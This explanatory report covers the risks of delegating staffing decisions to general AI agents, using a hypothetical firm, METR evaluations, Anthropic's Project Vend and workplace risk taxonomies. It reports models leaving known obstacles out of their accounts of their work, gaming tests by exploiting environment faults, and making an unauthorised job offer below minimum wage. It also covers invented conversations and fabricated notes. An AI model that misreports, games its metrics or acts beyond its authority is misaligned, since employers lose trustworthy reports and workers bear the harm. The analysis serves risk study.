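# Organisational risks of highly general AI systems: delegation and automated hiring and firing

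## What does it mean to delegate work to a highly general AI system?

A highly general AI system can do many kinds of cognitive work from instructions in ordinary language, without being built for each one. Organisations have begun to give such systems work that managers used to do, including deciding whom to recruit and dismiss. The organisational risks are the harms that can result for the organisation, the people it employs or turns away, and outsiders. These harms can come from a system's own failures or from the way people and the system work together, and some may arise only when many organisations rely on similar systems.

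In an imaginary firm of 500 people, the managing director gives an AI system access to the company's mail, payroll and staff records, and writes one instruction: keep the firm staffed within budget. In March a warehouse supervisor resigns by email. The system reads the email, looks up what the post costs, searches the staff records for someone to promote, finds nobody and drafts a job advert. It also finds that overtime has pushed the wage bill over the quarterly limit, so the firm can afford a new supervisor on the old salary only if it saves money elsewhere.

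### What the firm has installed

The core of the system is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that takes text as input and produces text in reply. On its own, a language model could draft the supervisor's advert but could not post it. To post it, the firm needs an AI agent, which is a model that runs in a loop with tools and memory so that it can act as well as answer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the results back into input. When the model produces a request for the supervisor's salary, the harness runs the query against payroll and returns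 the figure. Reid and colleagues use "planning" to describe a pattern of behaviour, without implying understanding or intent, and "deciding" is best read the same way.

A narrow tool is software built for one defined task, such as ranking CVs or flagging suspected fraud. Narrowness and agency are separate properties. Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines and self-driving cars, though narrow, also run in loops. A chatbot without tools is general but does not run in a loop. The firm's agent is both general and agentic, so it can take on almost any office task and act on the result.

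Generality is a matter of degree. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks, even if they all fall within a single field. For example, a biology model that solves chemical synthesis equations and also generates treatment plans counts. By that standard, a model that wrote job adverts, screened applications and answered questions about parental leave would be general too, even if it were useless for anything but personnel work. The agent in the example is more general, because the same model can also read a lease or a cash-flow forecast.

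An AI system can handle a wide range of tasks without handling them all equally well. Reid and colleagues describe the abilities of current agents as "jagged", high in some domains and low in others, and list failings that a human colleague would rarely show in the same form, such as fabricated answers and sensitivity to small changes in the wording of a request. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a language model has some general competence because it writes a good letter and reads a balance sheet correctly, although an employer would assume this of a new colleague who did the same.

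### Authority moves, accountability stays

Delegating means giving a system a task and the authority to make the decisions the task requires. The managing director specified a result but not how to achieve it. The agent could keep the firm staffed within budget by hiring agency staff, freezing a vacancy, shortening hours or dismissing someone, and the instruction rules out none of these. The agent's scope of authority, meaning the actions it has permission to take, is therefore vague, while the set of actions it can technically take is quite definite and probably wider. A login that lets it read salaries may also let it change them, though nobody at the firm decided that it should be allowed to stop someone's pay.

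Someone who delegates a decision remains accountable for it. A managing director who leaves staffing to a personnel manager still answers to the board for the outcome, and the personnel manager answers to the managing director, with a bonus and a job at stake. An AI agent has no bonus or job to lose. If it dismisses the wrong person, someone at the firm has to explain and repair the mistake, regardless of who is legally liable.

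Delegating work to anyone creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. An agent in this sense is anyone who acts for another, such as a broker, a lawyer or a salaried manager. The agent knows more about the work than the principal, who gives the instructions, and may pursue different goals. An estate agent on commission, for example, may prefer a quick sale to a good price. The usual remedies are audits, well-designed pay and the threat of dismissal. Pay and the threat of dismissal work on people who care about money and their position, so a firm that rents an AI model has to rely mostly on clear instructions, limits on access, and checking.

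Tests of recent models have shown both halves of the problem. On the knowledge gap, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety document for the two models, which the company released in November 2026. In OpenAI's evaluations, they were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In the example, the system would report that the supervisor's post is filled without mentioning that the referee never replied.

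An AI system may also pursue something other than the goal it was given. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. The model often raised its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using disallowed methods, and METR detected this more often than with any public model it had run on the same agent software. The cheating made the measurement almost useless. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimated length of task the model could complete half the time ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Similarly, a staffing agent judged by the number of open vacancies could improve its score by deleting vacancies instead of filling them.

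The economists' version assumes an agent who understands the instruction but would rather do something else. An AI agent can also go wrong by misunderstanding the instruction. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, supported by mostly negative user feedback rather than measurement. Still, a managing director would find it hard to tell from the outside whether an agent had misread "within budget" or pursued the wrong goal.

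### Advising, seeking approval, carrying out

How much the managing director has delegated depends on what must happen before the agent's output takes effect. Suppose the agent works out that the firm could pay for the new supervisor by cutting one post in accounts.

- If it advises, it sends a memo with the figures, and a person takes the decision and does everything that follows.
- If it decides subject to approval, it picks the post, writes the dismissal letter, prepares the final payslip and waits for a manager to confirm. Reid and colleagues describe such approval checkpoints as something the harness can enforce.
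- If it decides and carries out, the letter goes to the employee, and the manager may hear of it from the employee.

One agent can hold all three degrees of authority at once. It might book interviews by itself, propose salaries for approval and only advise on dismissals.

In practice, the degrees of delegation overlap. Suppose 400 people apply for the supervisor's job, the agent ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications. The agent's role is formally advisory, but it has decided the outcome for the other 380 applicants because no person will open their files. Approval can also become cursory if a manager confirms sixty decisions in an afternoon.

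Each personnel decision also supplies material for the next. A firm words a job advert and chooses where to place it, searches for candidates, screens applications, runs tests and interviews, selects someone, and makes an offer with a salary. It then sets the new employee's shifts and tasks, assesses performance, decides whether to promote, disciplines, and in some cases dismisses. If the agent gives a packer a 6 a.m. shift that starts before any bus can get him there, logs his late arrivals, and writes his assessment from the log, then a dismissal for lateness rests on records that the agent itself produced. Those records will look consistent to a manager who reviews only the dismissal.

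### How far delegation has gone

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of the 595 survey respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Respondents were describing their own employers, and an organisation counts if it is scaling agents in any part of its business. The figures by department are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary of the same survey, reports that 12% of all respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. McKinsey also found that smaller companies were moving much more slowly than large ones. A firm of 500 people that uses one agent across its mail, payroll and staff records is probably well ahead of its peers.

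Whether it is wise to delegate work to an AI agent depends partly on how reliably the agent finishes what it starts. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task an agent should complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success against human time. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in early 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon was far shorter, at four hours according to the writer Naam's reading of METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The 16-hour figure is uncertain because only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, as The Decoder notes.

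For someone who delegates, the drop from 16 hours at 50% success to four hours at 80% matters more than either number. If both figures are taken at face value, the odds of success on METR's curve equal 16 divided by the length of the task in hours, so a one-hour task succeeds about 94% of the time. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) warns that some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. On this curve, only tasks of about 20 minutes or less reach that rate.

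METR would not endorse even that extrapolation, because it has too few tasks to measure success rates near 99%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Giving an agent smaller jobs may therefore improve reliability less than the curve predicts.

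Failures also tend to cluster in particular tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running OpenAI's older model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the tasks where results vary. A manager who has watched an agent handle ten resignations well therefore has some evidence that it can handle resignations, but little evidence that it can handle redundancies.

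In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a sceptical reply to the excitement over Mythos Preview, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that the chart covers only software work. METR concedes much of this. Its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and its times reflect how long a capable newcomer to the project would take. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no such criteria. None of these horizons measures personnel work, where much depends on what colleagues already know.

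Newer figures also suggest that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is METR's latest update and adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a working week long, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The rate of growth seems more certain than the task lengths themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different treatments of the human data changed doubling times by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

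In METR's update, the models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task closely resembles a staffing decision, but choosing between two plausible supervisors is more like these tasks than like fixing a bug.

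Figures from real workplaces are lower again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The rate varied widely with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and he concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. He grants that part of the gap arises because METR's times were set by newcomers, and an insider may do the same task up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would shrink METR's four hours to 24 minutes. But OpenAI's October agents were presumably newer than Mythos Preview and should have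 done better, so his point mostly holds.

Which tasks the managing director can sensibly delegate therefore depends on how soon someone would notice a mistake. If the agent leaves a gap in Tuesday's rota, warehouse staff will complain by Tuesday morning. If it wrongly rejects the best applicant for supervisor, she will take a job elsewhere and the firm will never find out about the mistake.

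## How do the risks of a general system differ from those of a narrow tool?

A narrow tool can also reject the best applicant for supervisor without anyone noticing. Suppose the firm had bought a CV-ranking classifier instead of the agent. A classifier is a program that learns from past examples to sort new cases into categories or score them. This one learns from the firm's earlier hires and scores each of the 400 applications from 0 to 100. If the scores are poor, the firm loses good applicants. The two systems differ in what else can go wrong and in how much the firm can find out beforehand.

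| | CV-ranking classifier | Staffing agent of the 500-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| Range of activities | Scores applications for one kind of job | Almost any office task, from job adverts to payroll |
| Form of instruction | Training examples and settings | A sentence in ordinary language |
| Output or action | A score, which has no effect until someone uses it | Emails, rota changes and payments |
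| Reach into data | The application form and CV | Mail, payroll and staff records |
| Memory | None from one applicant to the next | Notes and files that carry over between tasks |
| What a test before deployment can show | How often it errs at the one job it will do | How it handles the tasks in the test, and little about the rest |
| Effect of a vendor's update | New scores, which the firm can compare with the old ones | Possible changes in every task at once |

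Instructions in ordinary language leave gaps that training examples do not. A model told to "keep the firm staffed within budget" has to interpret that instruction again whenever something happens. Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what the principal meant and how the agent interprets it, and they list this gap among the conditions that lead agents to act outside their authority.

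When an AI system has memory, an error can persist after the task that produced it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another model, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a name that made the list seem real. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Similarly, if a staffing agent falsely noted that a packer had received a formal warning, the note could carry over into next year's assessment.

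Before buying the classifier, the firm could have experienced recruiters grade 2,000 old applications and count how often the program disagrees with them, separately for men and women. That tests everything the program does, and the result should hold as long as the applicants and posts stay similar. If the vendor later retrains the program, the firm can run the same applications again. No sample of past work covers the agent's job in this way. A new model behind the agent may also change its adverts, salary proposals and rotas all at once. Reid and colleagues add that suppliers are building agents into everyday office software, which makes them available to non-technical staff by default. A firm could therefore acquire a general system through an update to a product it bought for something else.

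### Activities that nobody can list

Under conventional risk management, an organisation assesses each new activity before it starts. Reid and colleagues argue that this procedure fails for general agents. An assessor needs a complete list of what the system will do. The classifier's list has one entry, so the assessor can work out who would be harmed by a wrong score, how often that will happen and who would notice. Nobody can complete the list for the agent, because the firm bought it to handle requests that nobody foresaw. The agent may also respond differently to the same request on different days. The assessor therefore has to approve behaviour that they can neither describe nor guarantee. According to Reid and colleagues, this is why many agents never leave the experimental stage.

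Even an agent with a fixed list of 20 tools can use them in about ten trillion different sequences over a ten-step task. It can also use each tool in many ways. With email alone, it can offer someone a job, accept a resignation or threaten a supplier.

A better reply is that nobody can list a human manager's activities either. A firm that recruits a personnel manager checks references and sets a probation period. Reid and colleagues consider two similar approaches for agents. An organisation could treat an agent like an apprentice and collect evidence over time, or it could approve each of the agent's plans instead of approving the agent. Under either approach, the agent has no job to lose, and the vendor's updates would weaken the evidence, since the firm might end the probation with a different model from the one it started with. The argument therefore shows that a list of activities is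 unsuitable for assessing general agents, but not that these agents do more harm than human managers.

The usual remedy is to narrow the permitted actions until the list fits. The firm might let its agent only book interviews and answer questions about leave. Reid and colleagues think this can be very valuable where an organisation has to make many simple decisions, but the agent loses most of its flexibility and its remaining uses are mainly procedural. Their consultations with industry in mid-2026 found this pattern among customer-facing agents, which extract data from documents or answer queries from a handbook. Most of the agent startups the team knew of sold tightly limited products. The managing director wanted one system to keep the firm staffed, but this remedy would give her several systems that each do a small part of the work, and a person would again have to combine their work.

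### The shopkeeper that tried to hire a guard

Anthropic's *Project Vend* gave an AI model a broad range of permitted actions. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. They instructed the model in a few plain sentences to make a profit by stocking popular products, and told it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, chat with customers, change prices and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and, without the model knowing, also acted as the wholesaler. The model kept notes on things such as its balance because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once.

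The shop lost money. The model found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and for a time directed customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, the model announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

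Ordinary pricing software could also have set bad prices, but it could not have failed as the model did at the end of March. The model invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never established what triggered this behaviour.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a follow-up to *Project Vend* (2025) describing a second phase with the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. The agent now had a customer database and could always see what it had paid for its stock, but it still had to go through a person to buy anything. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considered one of the most effective changes to be a fixed procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering a request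 for a new product.

A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, readers cannot tell from its figures how much each change contributed.

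The remaining failures were ones that no assessor would have listed for a vending machine. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law forbids. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shop agent tried to recruit that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. It needed only a chat message to make the offer, not a special tool, and it backed down when another employee objected.

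Many of the customers were Anthropic staff who enjoyed tricking the agent, and Anthropic had added no special defences. Ordinary customers would probably have provoked fewer failures, but the variety of failures is harder to explain this way. Failures are also more serious when the agent manages employees, as a language model did at Andon Market, a later shop.

### Decisions that cross departments

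The job offer to the guard arose from a problem with missing stock. It was an attempt at a cross-domain decision, in which one function of an organisation settles matters in another. In the 500-person firm, the overspend on overtime could lead to a dismissal as follows.

1. In finance, the agent caps warehouse overtime to bring the wage bill back under the quarterly limit.
2. In scheduling, the night staff can no longer stay on to load the early lorries, so the agent gives the packer the 6 a.m. shift that he cannot reach by bus.
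3. In the attendance records, he appears as late on nine days in April.
4. In personnel, the agent's monthly review picks out everyone with more than five late arrivals, and the agent drafts his dismissal for poor timekeeping.

Each step makes sense on its own. Finance needed a saving, the warehouse needed someone at six, and the personnel file lists nine late arrivals. No department decided to save money by dismissing the packer, and nobody weighed the saving against his job. Reid and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in systems of several agents, which they call diffuse causation. Many reasonable actions together cause the harm, and an investigator finds no decisive step. Better records help when the decisive step is merely hard to find, but not when there wasn't one.

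The agent can take all four steps without anyone seeing them. With separate narrow programs, someone usually passes the result from one department to the next, and the warehouse manager who signs the new rota may know where the packer lives. Separate programs could still produce the same chain if the rota software fed the attendance software, and so could four managers who never talk to each other.

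The example is hypothetical, and deliberate arrangements of this kind seem to be rare. As of mid-2026, Reid and colleagues had not seen organisations intentionally connect different agents across several business functions. But no such connection is necessary when a single agent has access to several departments' records.

A decision in one department can affect workers in another even where managers still make the decisions about those workers. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI agents at work, points out that targets generated by an AI system may influence how managers evaluate and direct workers. If the agent raises the hourly packing target to make up for the lost overtime, a supervisor who then marks the packer as slow has made the assessment herself, but the standard she applied came from a budget calculation.

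Broad access also lets the agent reuse data the firm gathered for another purpose. The packer sent payroll a doctor's letter to claim sick pay, and his door badge records when he enters so that the fire warden can count the people in the building. If the agent can read both records, it can use them to work out whose post to cut, and it may mention only "reliability" in its memo. The classifier could use only the application. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, but the agent's login may not reflect that restriction.

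Instructions to be discreet are a weak safeguard. Reid and colleagues explain that most language models learn to deal with one user at a time and have no reliable way to track who may see which information. They cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings leaked private details in roughly 40% of cases, despite explicit privacy instructions in the prompt. Those tests date from 2024 or earlier and used models that are now old. Yang and colleagues found in April 2026 that the ability to withhold information declines substantially as an interaction gets longer, which is a concern for a staffing agent that runs for months.

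### Language models as finance chiefs

Cross-domain decisions would be less worrying if AI systems were good at weighing one part of a business against another. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* with EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which a model acts as chief financial officer of a consumer lending company for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash and no debt.

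Each month the model can make up to 20 enquiries, such as checking the cash balance or projecting cash flow. It can then take one action: close the books, ask for outside capital, or do nothing. Only closing the books gives an accurate picture of the company's finances, but doing so uses up a month in which the model could have asked for capital. Capital arrives one to six months after a successful request, so a model that waits until cash is short may run out before the money arrives. If the balance falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. A company that survives scores five times its last twelve months' revenue, plus its remaining cash, minus $5,000 for every enquiry the model made.

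Two experienced finance professionals played the same simulation, and both kept the company alive, scoring $152.2 million on average. The spread in their figures implies that one borrowed almost nothing and the other about $150 million, so more than one strategy can work. The best of the eleven AI models, Qwen3.5-9B, scored $78.8 million on average and survived in 80% of its runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro survived in 50%, and five models failed in every run. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned. The two professionals had built up cash in the first 20 months.

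The models' failures are more informative than their scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 explored the company's position at the start, then did nothing in 99% of months until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B made forecasts throughout but never closed the books, and it put off raising money until it was nearly too late. The professionals closed the books in 94% of months and made only about one enquiry every five months. Han and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness was in committing scarce resources over time, not in analysing individual questions. A firm that had tested Qwen3.5-397B only on forecasting might well have put it in charge without discovering its other failures.

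Some of the numbers are unreliable. Han and colleagues stress that the small Qwen model beat a much larger Qwen model, but each had only five runs, of which the small model survived four and the larger one survived one. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in five. The headline figure, that 16% of runs survived, matches the paper's results only if Gemini 3.1 Pro is left out. Including it raises the average across models to 19%. The study also used a single, fairly simple agent design, and Project Vend suggests that better tools and a fixed procedure can improve results considerably. A monthly checklist might have stopped GPT-5.4 from idling.

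The study dates from March 2026 and omits the strongest models released since then. The only Anthropic model it tested was the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and it did not include Claude Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 models. The scores are therefore poor evidence of what an agent bought today would do with a budget, but better evidence that skill at the separate parts of a manager's job does not guarantee skill at the whole job.

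### Is the narrow tool safer?

Narrow tools have done serious harm without the flexibility of a general system. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters over cash shortfalls that its accounting software, Horizon, had wrongly shown. Fraud-detection software contributed to Uber drivers losing their work, in a case that reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Each program did few enough things that an assessor could have listed them in a minute, which makes checking possible, but someone still has to do it.

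A general system also has advantages over a classifier. A classifier that has learned to mark down gaps in employment will mark down an applicant who spent two years nursing her mother, and the form may give her nowhere to explain. An agent can read her cover letter. The broad access that led to the packer's dismissal could also let the agent look up the bus timetable and move him to a later shift. Agents can be easier to correct, too. In Project Vend, one message about the 1958 law made the agents drop the onion contract, whereas a classifier's owner would have to retrain it or change its rules. But the correction may not last, as when the discount codes returned.

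An agent can also explain its decisions, but the explanation may be wrong. It can give a clear account of why an applicant came seventh that doesn't describe how it produced the ranking. Reid and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes out can differ from the strategy it acts on. They still consider that reasoning one of the best available ways to monitor an agent, partly because a model cannot solve some tasks without writing out certain steps. An explanation given after the decision deserves less trust. After the episode with the blazer, Anthropic found that the shop agent's notes described a meeting that never took place, at which the agent had supposedly learned from the company's security staff that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke.

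Some narrow tools make decisions that are easier for applicants to check than a general system's. If a program gives ten points for a forklift licence and five for each year of warehouse experience, an applicant can add up her own score and see where she lost points.

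## How are the risks sorted into standalone, interaction and systemic levels?

An applicant who can add up her own score can catch a mistake in the program's arithmetic, but she can't tell whether a recruiter looked at the result before rejecting her, or whether the next warehouse she applies to uses the same program. Suppose she has run a night shift of 30 people for four years under the title "team lead", and applies to the 500-person firm for the supervisor's job. The agent treats her title as a junior post and puts her among the 380 rejections. This mistake belongs to the standalone level, which covers risks that arise from one AI system's own capabilities and failures. The recruiter then approves the whole list without opening her file. That failure belongs to the interaction level, which covers how people and the system work together. Four nearby warehouses use the same model, and it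 makes the same mistake there. Harm that spreads beyond one organisation, or that arises only when many systems are in use, belongs to the systemic level.

Different people could notice each part of the case. The vendor could discover the misreading by testing the agent on CVs with unusual job titles, but that test would not reveal a recruiter who approves 380 rejections at once. The firm could discover his habit by checking how many files he opens. Its own records show only one rejection, so someone would have to compare the records of all five employers to learn that they had turned away the same woman.

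The remedies differ too. If the recruiter overturns her rejection, the other four employers will still reject her. If the vendor corrects the model, the model will read her title properly for all five employers, but the recruiter will approve its next mistake just as quickly.

### Where the three levels come from

"Standalone", "interaction" and "systemic" are plain labels for the three layers described in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023). No published framework seems to use exactly these words. The paper calls the layers capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

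The scheme borrows from safety engineering. Industries that handled hazardous materials used to check each component of a plant separately and judge the plant safe if every component passed. This approach suits a fixed process but fails where people and software can affect each other in many ways, because harm can then arise even when every component works as designed. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that testing an AI system on its own can show that harm is possible, but whether anyone is harmed depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what setting.

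Their example is misinformation. A tester can measure how often a model produces false statements. Finding out whether readers believe those statements requires a study of readers, because belief depends on things such as clear labelling. Any harm to public knowledge depends on institutions such as fact-checkers.

In this original version, the layers are places to look for a risk, and the same risk can appear at all three. An organisation can study them at the same time because they are not stages, and the boundaries between them are gradual. Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the safety tests that existed in October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer. Few examined people using a system or the effects on society.

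Others have since used the scheme to classify individual risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) uses a language model to sort descriptions of risks into the three layers, and its instructions to the model include a rule for risks that seem to belong to more than one.

### A version for agents at work

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa and colleagues adapted the scheme to AI agents in the workplace. At the capability layer, they distinguish between the agents, their goals and the environment the agents act in, such as databases and other software. A quality-control agent could halt production by marking every item defective to maximise its detection score, like the staffing agent that deletes vacancies to improve its score.

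At the human interaction layer, they distinguish five relationships:

- Between agent and human, a recruiter may come to rely on the agent's ranking and stop opening files.
- Between one human and another, an agent's targets may change how a supervisor judges a packer.
- Between human and environment, a warehouse laid out for robots may endanger the people who walk through it.
- Between human and goal, nurses may feel pressure to follow an automated triage score against their own judgement.
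- Between human and the system as a whole, responsibility may be so widely spread that a worker cannot understand or contest a decision.

The systemic level covers wider effects that develop more slowly. For example, widespread use of AI management software may shift bargaining power towards employers, and AI agents that favour established solutions may gradually narrow a profession's knowledge.

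La Malfa and colleagues then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate scenarios of what could go wrong. For each of 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database of jobs, they gave the model the task and a description of the three layers. It generated roughly four scenarios per task, 8,356 in all. Each scenario has a layer, a severity from minimal to critical, and a mode of use, which is either automation, where the agent does the task without the worker, or augmentation, where it helps the worker do it.

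They matched the scenarios to an existing list of generative-AI risks and added categories for those that did not fit. They also included 222 reported workplace incidents and 11 failures from a live test of agents. This produced 15 categories. The table covers only the generated scenarios, and its last column gives the percentages at the standalone, interaction and systemic levels.

| Category | Share of all scenarios | High or critical severity | Augmentation | Standalone / interaction / systemic |
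|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 30.6% | 88% | 69% | 45 / 51 / 4 |
| Capability erosion | 21.3% | 21% | 97% | 2 / 91 / 7 |
| Operational failures | 8.9% | 60% | 17% | 71 / 9 / 20 |
| Defective outputs | 8.0% | 35% | 57% | 50 / 47 / 2 |
| Reputational risks | 6.2% | 55% | 28% | 8 / 23 / 70 |
| Financial losses | 5.8% | 70% | 9% | 35 / 7 / 57 |
| Physical risks | 5.6% | 91% | 32% | 61 / 30 / 9 |
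| Discriminatory outcomes | 4.2% | 89% | 26% | 59 / 18 / 23 |
| Psychological and social risks | 4.1% | 25% | 88% | 11 / 77 / 12 |
| Strategic failures | 3.5% | 71% | 19% | 89 / 3 / 8 |
| Employment displacement | 1.0% | 93% | 1% | 2 / 1 / 96 |
| Societal functioning risks | 0.4% | 92% | 12% | 15 / 6 / 79 |
| Environmental and ecosystem risks | 0.4% | 84% | 3% | 43 / 3 / 53 |
| Manipulative behaviour | 0.1% | 50% | 38% | 50 / 38 / 12 |
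| Geopolitical and security risks | 0% | – | – | – |

About 47% of the scenarios fall at the interaction level, 37% at the standalone level and 16% at the systemic level, weighted by category size.

Erroneous actions form the largest category, and most of them are high severity. In the most common type, an agent misreads data, context or intention, as with the team lead's job title. Wrong recommendations are the next most common. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these failures happen between the agent and the human, not inside the model, because a person is usually present and acts on the wrong answer. Their labels only partly support this, since they place 45% of erroneous actions at the standalone level. An agent that misreads a CV has a fault regardless of who acts on the result.

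Capability erosion is the loss of workers' skills, and in most of these scenarios the skill they lose is oversight. Like the recruiter, workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. Only about a fifth of the scenarios in this category are rated high or critical in severity, because the loss is gradual.

La Malfa and colleagues also find that automation is associated mainly with risks to the organisation, such as financial losses and operational failures, while augmentation is associated mainly with risks to the worker. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, because a worker can lose skills on the job only if she keeps it, and an agent displaces her only if it takes over her work. Physical risks and employment displacement are exceptions, since they fall on people but come mostly from automation. Even so, a firm that keeps a recruiter in the process exchanges some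 risks for others.

### Can imagined risks count as evidence?

The percentages in the table describe what GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, produced when asked what could go wrong. La Malfa and colleagues say that the figures do not show how often anything happens at work. The 30.6% means that the model often gave errors as an answer. The scenarios cover all three layers, as expected, because the instructions told the model to consider each one. The low numbers for society as a whole are equally weak evidence, because a model asked about one accountant's task is unlikely to describe what happens when every accountant uses the same agent. La Malfa and colleagues give much the same explanation.

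Forty-five workers from ten occupations rated some of the scenarios for plausibility, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5. Workers in the same occupation rated the same ten scenarios, so the 450 ratings cover 100 scenarios, or 1.2% of the collection. A plausible scenario may still be very unlikely. For example, a warehouse supervisor would find it plausible that a lorry will hit the loading bay tomorrow, even though it probably won't. The workers did not rate severity, mode of use or layer, so no worker checked the labels behind the last three columns of the table.

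Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated the whole collection and gave an average plausibility score of 4.81. When GPT-4o rated 370 of the scenarios again, the two models agreed 98.9% of the time on whether the score was positive, neutral or negative. This is limited evidence that the ratings are reliable, because two models that give nearly everything a positive score will nearly always agree.

The last row of the table best shows what the method misses. Real incidents required a category for geopolitical and security risks, but the model had produced no scenarios that belonged in it. The model also produced few scenarios about fabrication (57), although invented facts caused much of the trouble in Anthropic's shop and in the AI Village.

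Incident databases have the opposite weakness. They record only harm that someone noticed and reported, so they miss changes such as a recruiter no longer reading applications carefully. The scenarios are therefore useful as a checklist, but a firm should not use the percentages to decide where to spend its money.

### Sorting by who can act, by cause and by subject

Reid and colleagues sort risks by who can control them, using three tiers that depend on the rules two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, both agents belong to the firm, such as one that screens applicants and one that books interviews, and the firm can change or stop either. Under federated governance, several organisations' agents interact under agreed rules, for example on a recruitment platform where employers' agents deal with those of staffing agencies. The firm can enforce the rules but cannot change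 the other side's agent. In an open environment, there are no common rules. An applicant's own agent might write to the firm from anywhere, so the firm has to verify everything it receives.

The tiers are cumulative, because the risks of a single organisation's agents remain when those agents start dealing with outsiders. A deployment decision can move a firm into a new tier even if its technology stays the same. If a managing director lets the staffing agent answer emails from strangers, the firm has entered the open environment, perhaps without the director realising it.

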